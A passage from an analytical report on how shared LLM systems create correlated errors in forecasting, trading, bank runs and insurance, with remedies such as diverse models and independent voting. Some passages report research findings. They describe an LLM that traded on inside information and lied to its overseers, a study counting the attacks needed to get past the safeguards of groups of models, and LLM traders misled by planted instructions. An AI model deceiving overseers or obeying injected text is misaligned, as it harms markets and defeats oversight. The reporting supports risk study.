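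Ballestero and colleagues also changed the models' randomness setting. The lowest setting increased agreement under all three rewards, while the highest reduced it by an amount that could be due to chance. Telling LLMs that they faced an identical copy had little effect on average, but it made models that do not reason step by step much better at differing. Giving each copy the age, occupation and other characteristics of a different human participant made the results more like those of people, but the copies still matched too often when rewarded for differing.

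The naming questions involve no signals, so they cannot measure how much weight an agent gives to public evidence. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it gives agents a public number and varies how much their payoffs depend on what others do. Fifty GPT-5 agents each decided whether to join a project. Each knew its own private value for the project and a publicly announced cost, and earned a bonus for every agent that joined. The experimenters set the bonus at 0.25 or 0.75 and scaled the costs so that, in equilibrium, participation should fall in a straight line from 50 agents at the lowest cost to none at the highest.

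The agents responded too weakly to the public cost, and the larger bonus made this worse. The line fitted to their choices ran from about 45 participants to 3 at the smaller bonus, but only from 34 to 14 at the larger one. Showing the agents earlier rounds helped a lot when costs had been rising or falling steadily, but much less when costs had changed erratically. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly extending past trends instead of working out what the others would do.

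This is weak evidence against overweighting, because the announced cost is part of the payoff, not a noisy reading of an unknown state. But it shows that stronger dependence on others does not necessarily make an LLM more responsive to a public number. If the same difficulty arose in the shipping test, the weight on the bulletin could stay well below the predicted 0.50.

### Traders that ignore the crowd

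LLMs can give public evidence too little weight when they are rewarded only for being right. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), two Federal Reserve economists used four LLMs to repeat an experiment that had tested 32 financial professionals. Traders decided in turn whether to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each saw all the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee compared the LLMs' average decisions with those of the professionals.

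In one version, the price already reflected everything that could be learned from earlier trades, so traders did best by following their own signals. The LLMs fully followed their signals in 61% of decisions, and the professionals in 46%. The professionals ignored their signals to follow the crowd in about 5% of decisions, and the LLMs never did.

In the other version, copying the crowd could be profitable because the computer that set prices had no data on whether any trader had inside information, so it adjusted the price too slowly after each trade. The LLMs followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and again never copied the crowd, although copying was the best choice in 37% of cases. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the 70% accuracy of its private signal, valuing the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was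 bad. The correct values, which also account for the earlier trades, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in either case.

This behaviour was easy to change. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the LLMs followed the crowd profitably in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0. The guidance greatly increased the influence of public evidence, even though the LLMs received no reward for matching. An experimenter who changes the reward in the shipping test must therefore keep the rest of the prompt identical, or the wording could produce the effect. Colours also made a difference, as the LLMs followed their signals 98.5% of the time when green stood for good news and red for bad, but only 51% of the time when the colours were reversed.

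The models in this experiment are old; the newest is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results also come from calm, simplified markets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

*Steering the Herd* (2025) reports a bias that may help explain why LLMs resist following the majority. Its LLM agents underreacted to private signals that agreed with their existing beliefs and overreacted to signals that contradicted those beliefs. A contrary private signal could therefore lead an agent to depart from the majority even when the public evidence was fairly strong.

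### How many layers of guessing LLMs can manage

An LLM that reasons further than people do would come closer to the full equilibrium weight, and so would overweight the bulletin more. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), LLMs played a game in which everyone picks a number and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Each step of reasoning about the other players leads to a lower number, and most of the LLMs chose lower numbers than people do. The game is a standard textbook example, so the LLMs may have memorized the solution. The game also involves no private or public evidence.

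*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether agents could infer one another's evidence. Three AI agents with different private signals traded a security that paid out if the answer to a question was yes. Their signals together determined the answer, so perfectly rational traders would have pushed the price of the correct outcome to 1. The median price came close to 1 in the two easiest of four puzzles, but reached only 0.73 in the third and 0.50 in the hardest, no better than chance. Galanis concludes that the agents struggled when a puzzle needed more than two levels of reasoning about others, roughly the same limit as in people.

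In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier puzzles but not on the hardest. On that puzzle, fewer markets were confidently wrong and more stayed near 0.50. If the same limit applies to the freight traders, their weight on the bulletin would be about 0.32 to 0.39, and they would be better off with the bulletin than without it. Models released since then may reason further, which would increase the weight.

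Galanis also varied the market's opening price between 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Every trader saw this price, but it contained no information about the answer, so any lasting influence would mean that traders gave it too much weight. It had no detectable effect on average, but it did have one in the hardest puzzle. An uninformative public number may therefore have the most influence when agents cannot work out the answer from better evidence.

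### Runs on funds and banks

Investors in a fund have a stronger reason to care what the others do, because early withdrawals can force the fund to sell assets cheaply and leave less for those who stay. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests LLM investors in this situation. When everyone could see that the fund's condition was clearly good or clearly bad, the LLMs did what the theory predicts. When its condition was in between, so that each investor's best choice was to do what the others did, LLMs with identical prompts formed different beliefs about one another, and only some withdrew.

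Public knowledge of the fund's condition was therefore not enough to coordinate the agents. Their behaviour became more alike when each instead received a slightly different private reading, with agents withdrawing when their readings fell below roughly the same threshold. A related theory by Morris and Shin predicts this pattern. In that theory, private readings help investors coordinate because an investor with a bad reading expects others to have bad readings too. Making information private does not always make a group more diverse, so an analyst has to test the particular decision the agents face.

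Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning investors, simple programs that learn by trial and error. These coordinated better than the LLMs, but when the fund's investment could default, they withdrew too often, even when the investment was sound. A program that stayed and lost money became less likely to stay again, so it seldom learned that staying usually paid. Many such programs could make the same mistake without any of them overweighting a public signal.

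LLMs were much less stable in other experiments. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), 15 copies of one model acted as depositors in a bank that would survive if enough of them kept their money in. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of episodes. In a similar game where lenders decided whether to renew a loan, the borrower failed in 83%.

The depositors in this experiment made decisions over 12 rounds and saw the bank's condition worsen as others left, so early withdrawals could set off later ones. The method may also have added to the failures, because each agent reported a probability of withdrawing and the simulation drew its action at random. A depositor that reported a 5% chance in every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point. Neither this experiment nor the European Central Bank's varied the reward for matching while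 holding the signals fixed. They therefore show when groups run, but not how much weight their members give to public information.

### Copying without a reward for matching

LLMs ignored the crowd in Hansen and Lee's market but copied it when Hashemi and colleagues asked them to recommend songs. The kind of private evidence they had probably explains much of the difference. The traders had a signal with a stated accuracy of 70% and could calculate a price from it with one line of arithmetic. The song agents had only lyrics and their own judgement, and no correct answer to calculate. An experimenter could test this explanation by presenting the traders' private evidence in a vague news story instead of as a number.

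Agents can also misjudge what the rest of the group believes. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) describes agents that decide correctly alone but do worse after reading ambiguous messages from others. These agents treat the messages as evidence of a group view that the members' recorded private decisions do not support. Public statements can therefore have too much influence even when agents are not rewarded for agreeing.

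More information about other agents can also spread bad behaviour. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a common fund. The group did best when agents knew nothing about one another, because those that could observe others mostly imitated low contributions. In a version where the group earned nothing unless contributions reached a threshold, total welfare was 3,628 with no information and 2,793 with full information. Welfare did not fall steadily as information increased, because seeing others' contributions also helped the agents reach the threshold together.

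Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages, which take the same tool away from many investors at once, to study whether generative AI encourages trading. Ballestero and colleagues cite a natural experiment by Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) as field evidence that access to generative AI created a monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. But losing access to a tool removes its tendencies, its errors and the documents it retrieves at once, while the reward for matching other traders stays the same. If trades become less alike during an outage, the tool was making them alike, but overweighting of the shared signal need not be the reason. It would be more informative to compare investors who must sell within days with those who can hold for years. If a coordination motive were responsible, the outage should reduce similarity more among the short-term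 investors, who care most about what the next buyer will believe.

### When to expect overweighting

Overweighting of a public signal is most plausible when agents gain from matching one another, can at least roughly predict what the others will do, and have private evidence more precise than the public signal. The laboratory evidence for this comes from people. Experiments have shown that most LLMs respond to a reward for matching, but not that this response makes them give more weight to a public signal. Without such a reward, LLMs with clear numerical evidence of their own tend to give public evidence too little weight. They are more easily influenced by others when their own evidence is vague, the problem is too hard for them, or another agent has set an example.

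The importers can run a simpler test on their own products by adding five days to the figure in a copy of the bulletin and changing nothing else. If the forecast rises by one day, the product is giving the bulletin a weight of 0.20, which the bulletin's precision justifies. If the forecast rises by two and a half days, the product is overweighting the bulletin. The importers should then remove any instruction to consider rivals' forecasts and repeat the test. If the result is the same, the product is probably overestimating the bulletin's reliability, which the importers could correct by giving it the bulletin's past errors.

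## Estimating how badly the whole group can fail at once

The importers can now work out how much each forecast depends on the bulletin and on the base model. They still need to know how often most of the ten forecasts will be badly wrong in the same month, and the average error rate is almost no help with that.

Suppose an insurer covers all ten products against missed delivery dates and can afford to pay at most five claims a month. Each product goes badly wrong in 10% of months, so the insurer expects one claim a month. If the errors are independent, six or more claims arrive in 0.015% of months, or about once in 570 years.

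Suppose that a common shock, such as a closed canal, occurs in 5% of months and makes all ten products fail. In the other months each product fails on its own 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. Half of each product's errors then come from the shock. The insurer still expects one claim a month, but it gets six or more about once every 20 months.

The error correlation between any two products is now 0.47, but the insurer cannot determine its risk from that number alone. Months might instead vary gradually in difficulty, with the products failing independently given that difficulty. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, this pattern can have the same error rate and correlation as the common shock but a different chance that all the products fail at once.

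| Pattern of errors | Error correlation | Six or more fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.015% | Almost never |
| Common shock | 0.47 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Months of varying difficulty | 0.47 | 6.9% | 1.1% |

The insurer cannot distinguish these patterns from a short record. A shock that occurs in 5% of months has a 54% chance of not occurring for a year, and the insurer would need 59 months without one to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Hundreds of forecasts don't help if they come from the same few months. By the time the insurer had enough data, the importers would probably have replaced their products.

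The insurer can learn more from the history of the shocks than from the history of the products. It can look up how often in the past several decades transit times have jumped by a week or more, then test the products on invented episodes of that kind or on real ones too recent to be in the models' training data.

### How a shared error becomes a large loss

The insurer can survive five claims in an ordinary bad month, but a sixth would bankrupt it and leave all the importers without cover. Many institutions have a threshold like this, including banks, which can repay only some of their depositors at once.

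Borrowing, or leverage, makes thresholds easier to reach. A fund with $10 million of its own and $90 million of debt can invest $100 million. If its assets lose 5% of their value, the fund loses half of its own money. To get back to ten dollars of assets for every dollar of its own, it has to sell $45 million of the remaining $95 million. If many funds have made the same mistake, their sales push prices down and force further sales.

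Speed matters because it leaves less time to correct the mistake. Business Quarter contrasts a system that produces information for someone to review with one that can start transactions or change business records. A wrong forecast that a manager reads the next morning does much less damage than one that has already triggered a thousand orders.

The error also lasts longer if nobody has a system that produces a different result. One importer with satellite tracking could have warned the other nine that the ships were going around Africa. If the port, the bank and the insurer all use products built on the same base model, their forecasts will seem to confirm the error.

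### Investors who must run or stay

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models how AI could affect a run on the financial system. Each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. The state θ is now the system's resilience, the share of investors it can lose before it collapses. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c, and earns b if the system survives, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is above c/b. Economists call such decisions *strategic complements*, because each investor who runs gives the others more reason to run.

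Each investor first sees only a private reading of θ. An investor on the borderline between running and staying doesn't know how its reading compares with everyone else's, so it treats every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The system survives if that share is below θ, which makes the chance of survival equal to θ. The borderline is therefore at

θ* = c/b

If c/b is 0.4, a system that could survive the loss of 39% of its investors still collapses, even though it would have survived if everyone had stayed.

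Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI changes this in three ways. First, more precise private readings leave the threshold θ* where it is but make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. When readings are noisy, some investors run from a sound system and others stay in a failing one. When readings are very precise, nobody runs if θ is just above θ* and everybody runs if it is just below. A supervisor would then no longer see the few early withdrawals that might have served as a warning.

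If investors' public signal is precise enough compared with their private ones, the model has more than one possible outcome. The same level of resilience θ can lead to a run if everyone expects one, and to calm if nobody does. In the beauty contest, a better public signal changes agents' actions gradually, whereas here it can make a collapse possible at a level of resilience that used to be safe. Danielsson and Uthemann count shared training data and similar model designs as part of this public information. That is a stretch, because investors don't know they share a hidden error.

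The effect of speed has its own formula. Suppose human investors who try to run succeed with probability p, AI investors always succeed, and μ is the share of investors that are AI. More of the attempted withdrawals now go through, which raises the threshold to

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 if all the investors are people, 0.3 if half are AI and 0.4 if all are AI. If every level of resilience between 0 and 1 were equally likely, replacing all the people with AI would double the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%, even though no investor's information had become worse.

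Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to calm markets on ordinary days but make extreme events worse, so crises that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. The formulas don't include time, so this timing is a judgement about markets, not a result of the model. Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI is likely to be least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from the last and no training data can show how the politicians and regulators of the day will react.

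The model treats AI as a rational maximizer, which fits some systems better than others. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that Q-learning programs were prone to runs, while LLMs were less prone to them but behaved unpredictably.

### Good and bad information in a simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests actual LLMs in a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The other traders bought and sold at random. As LLMs replaced them, the price followed the true value more closely, because the LLMs could see a reasonably accurate estimate of that value and traded towards it.

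In another version, every LLM also read comments claiming that the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In an all-LLM market, the price was then five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The false comments included instructions to act on the lower figure, so part of this result may come from LLMs following instructions rather than misjudging the asset. Even so, it shows that the same agreement can make a market better or much worse, depending on what the agents read.

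Ross and colleagues also gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar their decisions were after accounting for each model's response to the gap between price and value. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs are drawn from only seven models and overlap heavily, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would. The decisions were similar enough that averaging any number of such models would leave about half of a single model's variance.

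### A market of AI-managed portfolios

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses that last figure in a much larger simulation, where AI agents manage the savings of many clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US companies, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. The underlying price movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022. The agents follow formulas and aren't LLMs.

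An agent's view has one part common to all AI models, one part specific to its provider and one part specific to the client. The average correlation between two agents' views is

(1 − h)[ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ)H]

where h is the client's share of the variance, ρₓ is the share of the remainder common to all models, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H 0.66. With ρₓ = 0.48 and h = 0.4, the correlation is 0.49, so any number of clients is equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors. Spreading the clients over unlimited providers would raise this only to 3.5, because ρₓ would remain.

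This floor depends heavily on h, which Kohli does not measure directly. The clients would be equivalent to 1.5 investors if h were 0.2 and to 6.1 if it were 0.8.

Kohli then derives a multiplier for forced selling. Suppose each 1% fall in prices makes the agents sell enough to cause a further fall of κ%. That fall causes more selling, and the rounds add up to

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

A 4% fall becomes 8% if κ is 0.5 and 20% if κ is 0.8. If κ is 1 or more, the fall has no limit under the formula. κ is larger when agents manage more of the market, when more of them follow the same selling rule, and when there are fewer buyers.

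In the full simulation, the multiplier hardly matters. Its formula assumes that twice as much selling moves prices twice as far, but in real markets the effect grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the amount sold. Each round of selling therefore lowers prices less than the one before, and the cascades die out. Even when Kohli restored the harsher assumption of proportional price moves and gave every agent an automatic selling rule, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which would turn a 4% fall into 4.3%.

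The large losses came from many agents selling at once. Kohli looks at five-day falls caused by the agents' own trading and reports the size that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. That fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the danger.

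Concentration on a few providers did not increase these market-wide losses. Agents mostly use their views of individual companies to move money from one share to another, which can crowd investors into the same shares without making them leave the market. The agents sold everything at the same time because their risk rules reacted to the same price movements, whichever company's model had picked the shares.

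When only one provider made an error, the market fell further if that provider had more of the clients. A false pessimistic reading lowered the market by 1.05% when the provider had 80% of the clients, 0.67% when it had 40%, and 0.19% when it had 10%. If the error reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% however the clients were divided. More providers would also mean more chances for one to fail, so diversification replaces rare large falls with smaller, more frequent ones.

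Kohli tested countermeasures with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Countermeasure | Change in extreme losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No detectable change |
| More client-specific views | 3% to 6% higher |
| Random noise added to agents' views | Up to 12% higher |
| Trades spread over five or ten days | 24% or 36% lower |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | 43% to 52% lower |
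| A limit on agents' trading when it surges | 27% to 59% lower |
| Five-day trading, varied settings and a limit together | 63% lower |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and it lowered extreme losses by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Used alone, varied settings worked well for rules that sell when volatility rises, while slower trading worked better for rules that sell after a client has lost a certain amount.

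Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents would have deepened the 2020 fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined countermeasures. They would not have deepened the slower falls of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

These numbers come from one market design, which includes only large US companies and no investors who would deliberately buy what the agents were selling or sell ahead of them. The most useful finding for an analyst is that, across 240 simulated markets, a measure based on the agents' combined trading predicted 56% of the variation in later extreme losses, whereas the concentration of providers predicted none. A group can fail together because its members share a rule for acting on forecasts, and testing the forecasts alone would not detect this.

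### Weaknesses passed on by a common teacher

All the calculations so far treat shocks as accidents, but an attacker can choose the input that most systems handle badly. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different attacks someone would need to get past the safeguards of a given share of a group of models. The group has a common weakness if one attack works on every model, but separate weaknesses if each model requires a different attack, even if every model is easy to break.

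They used this measure to study *distillation*, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. For a group of eight models from five developers, the average number of attacks needed was initially 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after all eight were trained on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For a group of six models that were more closely related, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

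Training a group of ten small models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered their average individual resistance by 5.3% but the group measure by 15.0%, so testing the models one at a time would have missed much of the decline. Some of the decline may come from the extra training itself. Researchers could isolate the shared teacher's effect by comparing these groups with one in which every model learned from a different teacher. The counts are also estimates from particular search methods, so a better search might need fewer attacks.

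The result matters for tracing shared errors because distillation can connect products whose base models come from different companies. A buyer who chose three developers to reduce the risk of shared errors could still have three products distilled from the same teacher model.

### Official warnings and observed events

In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*. The paper finds that one technology can expose banks and asset managers to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Banks also depend on AI providers indirectly, through the companies they lend to. The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.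 The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also lists heavy reliance on a few outside providers as an operational risk.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), which monitors the EU's financial system, ranked the features of AI that could worsen a crisis. It put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, ahead of the concentration of providers and the similarity of models.

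The St. Gallen and Zurich report extends the concern beyond finance to failures that could spread across many businesses and whole industries (University of St.Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). Such risks are becoming harder for insurers to price, according to *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026). The interviews for the report took place between July and September 2026. Its researchers do not claim that AI will necessarily cause widespread simultaneous failures.

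Automated systems have already failed together, and the clearest cases predate LLMs. In October 1987, institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion under formulas that sold shares as prices fell, as Kohli recounts. In August 2007, computer-driven funds with similar holdings sold at the same time. Trading programs with similar rules contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to Ross and colleagues.

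| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Automated traders can sell together and deepen a crash | Real events in 1987, 2007 and 2010, with much simpler programs |
| LLMs make many of the same errors | Tests of real models |
| Distillation can spread weaknesses | Laboratory tests of real models |
| False information can turn LLM traders against the truth | Real models in a simulated market |
| AI-managed savings would deepen fast crashes | Formula-driven agents in a simulated market |
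| Faster AI investors make runs more likely | A mathematical model |
| One AI failure could hit many industries | Opinions of officials and experts |

### The case that this is a catastrophic risk

A catastrophe here means harm that society could not repair quickly, or at all. The argument for expecting one starts with AI systems checking other AI systems. Suppose a system makes a harmful error in 10% of tasks, and a checker misses 10% of those errors. If the two fail independently, 1% of tasks end in an undetected error, and a second, equally good checker reduces this to 0.1%. If they instead share the common shock from the insurer's example, the rate is 5.3% with one checker and 5.0% with two, and adding more checkers of this kind cannot bring it below 5%.

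Real models show signs of such overlap. All nine LLM judges in the panel were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. The overlap may grow as models become more capable.

Correlated errors can include misconduct. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which an LLM, told to maximize profits and obey securities law, traded illegally on inside information and then lied to its overseers. If thousands of firms used that model, similar pressure could produce similar misconduct at many of them at once, and a checker built on the same model might accept the same justifications for it. An attacker who found a common weakness could also exploit it to make many systems fail simultaneously.

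People may also stop being an independent check. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that human experts can't effectively supervise decisions made at machine speed, and that firms gain an advantage by removing them. Each firm can reasonably choose the most capable model and the least delay, but together the firms remove the human experts who might have noticed an error their models share.

### The case against

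The simultaneous failures of automated traders did not destroy the financial system, and the Flash Crash reversed quickly. Markets now halt trading after large falls, and central banks can lend in an emergency. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a central bank that commits in advance to stopping prices from falling beyond a certain point can prevent some runs, because investors no longer gain by running ahead of a deeper fall. Kohli's cascades also die out without intervention.

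Deployments differ more than base models do. Two firms can give the same model different instructions, documents and permissions, and only one might let it act without approval. LLMs behaved unpredictably in the ECB's experiment, which is a nuisance for each firm but makes perfectly synchronized action less likely. Only about 20% of EU enterprises used any AI technology in 2025, according to EconoTimes, and many of those uses cannot cause a catastrophe.

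Most measured errors, such as the nine judges' mistakes about the logic of short texts, are also harmless. The correlation between systems taking the same dangerous action on the same day could be much lower or higher than the correlation between their wrong answers on a test.

The good record so far is only modest evidence of safety, because AI agents that act without approval are new, and a few years could pass without a shock even if such shocks were fairly common. Backstops designed for markets may not help in a hospital or a power grid. Still, the evidence supports only the claim that shared AI systems could plausibly make a financial crash several percentage points deeper. A disaster beyond repair would require a chain of failures that nobody has yet measured.

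The weakest part of any estimate is the assumption that the outside check is independent of the systems it checks. If a common shock occurs in 5% of months and the check misses 1% of such shocks, the chance of an uncontained failure within a year is 0.6%. If the check misses half of the shocks because it relies on the same models, the chance is 26%. These rates are invented, but no plausible change in the systems' average accuracy would change the result as much.

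### What would change the estimate

The strongest evidence for a higher estimate would be a real incident in which products from several developers took the same harmful action at about the same time. Without such an incident, companies could plant known errors in the work of their AI systems and record how many the AI checkers miss. The estimate should rise if the checkers mostly miss errors that the working systems also fail to recognize, and if people catch them only after they have caused damage. It should also rise if firms remove human approval from decisions involving borrowed money, medical treatment or essential services.

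Justifying a lower estimate would take more than another year without a group-wide failure. Firms could feed the same false document to many deployed products in a controlled drill. If the products reacted differently, or if people and unrelated systems stopped the error in time, that would be good evidence that real deployments are less alike than their base models. Finding that errors correlate much less on dangerous actions than on test questions would also support a lower estimate.

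The importers can run a small version of this drill. They could give all ten products an invented bulletin about a closed canal, count how many would book trucks for the wrong week, and check whether anyone at the port, the bank or the insurer noticed the mistake without asking a product built on the same base model.

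## Choosing a remedy

Suppose the drill shows that all ten products would have booked trucks for the wrong week, and that nobody noticed. The importers could try several remedies, but most address only one cause of shared error, and some make another cause worse. Dropping the bulletin, for example, would raise their typical error from 6.6 to 8.2 days, because the base model is the main source of the error.

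### Adding a member that errs differently

A pool with a hidden common error needs a member that doesn't share it. Take nine estimates, each with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.391 with every other, the average that Kohli measured among nine LLM judges. Their average has an error variance of 0.459. A tenth estimate of the same kind lowers this only to 0.452. One independent estimate lowers it to 0.373, even if its own error variance is 2:

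1/(1/0.459 + 1/2) = 0.373

This calculation weights the newcomer and the average of the nine by their precisions, so the newcomer gets 19% of the weight. The exact weight matters little, since an equal share of one tenth gives 0.392. With the best weight, an independent newcomer could have about 30 times the error variance of each of the others and still help as much as adding a tenth member like the other nine.

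The gain shrinks quickly as the newcomer's correlation with the nine existing members rises. At a correlation of 0.2 with each, the pooled variance is 0.442. At about 0.25 the newcomer is no better than a tenth ordinary member, and at 0.32 it adds nothing. The analyst therefore has to measure this correlation before paying for the newcomer.

Choosing models from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.18 for all nine judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies.

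*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) tested a way of choosing models by measured dependence. The method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers give the most information about the right answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. Twelve LLMs judged whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. Five models chosen this way were wrong on 16.3% of queries, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A rule that penalized overlap without allowing for the structure of the errors did worse, at about 17.3%, because it selected weak models, including one that was right only 66% of the time.

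The gain is small for a method that needs thousands of checked answers. To combine five yes-or-no answers, the analyst has to estimate what each of 32 patterns implies. With 12 models there are 4,096 patterns, many of which never appear in the data. On a general-knowledge test, the error rate was about 14.1% with six models but 17.1% with all 13.

An unusual tenth product would benefit the association, but an importer that had to schedule its trucks with it would get a worse forecast. Buying the product as an extra for the association would therefore be fairer. The remedy is failing if the tenth product's correlation with the pool rises, which could happen if its developer changed the base model without announcing it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more shared errors among more accurate models, so the association should also measure the correlation again after every upgrade.

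### Collecting answers before agents see each other's

Asking one model many times is a poor substitute for asking several models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), models solved problems without seeing one another's work. Their errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 32 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, while four answers from different families are equivalent to 1.7.

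On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, a vote of four models got 21 right, while a vote of 32 answers from one model got 13. Some of that gap may be because the panel included stronger models. But when Liu matched the panels for size and accuracy, panels of different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher. The extra models cost the user more, though Liu found a cheaper arrangement that asks two models first and calls the other two only if the first two disagree. It matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 3.2 calls per contest problem, and 2.2 on an easier set.

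Having models answer separately does not remove errors they already share. When all four models agreed on a graduate-level science question, they were right only 77% of the time. Liu also found that voting did not beat the best single model when the models differed greatly in strength.

Agents that talk before they vote can lose much of their independence. For each of three small models, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies that read each other's answers with three copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved on the initial majority vote by about one percentage point or less, and it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than solitary reflection did. After twelve rounds of debate, the three copies together were worth close to one independent voter, while the copies that worked alone stayed substantially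 more independent.

The written arguments in a debate can make this hard to notice. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, before the agents had written any reasoning of their own. For one model, 65% of the changes made after reading peers' responses were already settled at that point, compared with 22% of the changes made alone. Much of the reasoning that followed therefore seems to have justified a choice the agent had already made.

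Debate sometimes corrects mistakes. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that groups gain when members move to a majority answer better than their own, and lose when they move to a worse one. But *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites earlier work in which the initial vote explained much of the gain credited to debate. The safest arrangement is to record every agent's first answer, tally those answers, and use any later discussion to decide which cases a person should check. This gives up some of the corrections debate would make. If most of the unanimous errors are already present in the first answers, agents copying each other was not the main problem.

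*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment system with a similar design. Twenty agents propose portfolios before they review each other's work, and another agent then builds the portfolio most unlike theirs, subject to a minimum ratio of expected return to risk. The paper reports a single run, which illustrates the design but does not test whether it improves decisions.

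### Changing what agents gain from matching

Hiding answers stops copying but does not end a beauty contest, because agents rewarded for matching can still coordinate on a public signal without seeing each other. Lowering r, the weight on matching, reduces this coordination. In the freight traders' case, cutting r from 0.75 to 0.5 brings most of the possible benefit, since it reduces the average squared error from 5 to 3.6, and removing the matching motive entirely reduces it only to 3.2.

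A trading firm could judge its agent by when the ships arrive instead of by what the next buyer will pay. The firm would wait longer for results and give up short-term profits from guessing what its rivals will do. Everyone who uses the market would benefit from the more accurate prices. But a firm that changed alone would lose to firms that kept judging their agents the old way, so an exchange or regulator may have to change the rules for all of them.

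The evidence that this would work on LLMs is indirect. In Ballestero and colleagues' naming experiment, rewards changed how often models gave the same answer, but not in every model. The owner can check by repeating the test with five days added to the bulletin. If the forecast moves as much as it did under the old reward, the remedy is not working. Agents whose outputs have to fit together should keep their incentive to match.

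### Improving the public signal or limiting who receives it

The port authority could also make the bulletin more accurate. With r = 0.75, the bulletin's typical error would have to fall from 4 days to 2.8 days before the traders did better with it than without it. The authority would pay for the extra data, and all the traders would gain.

If the authority cannot reach that level, it could send the bulletin to only some of the traders. Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, add this choice to Morris and Shin's model. A share P of agents receives the public signal and knows that the rest do not. Recipients have less reason to coordinate on it, because fewer others can. The best share is

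P* = (α + β)/(3rβ)

or everyone, if the formula gives more than 1. For the freight traders, it gives 56%. The recipients would then give the bulletin 30% of the weight instead of 50%.

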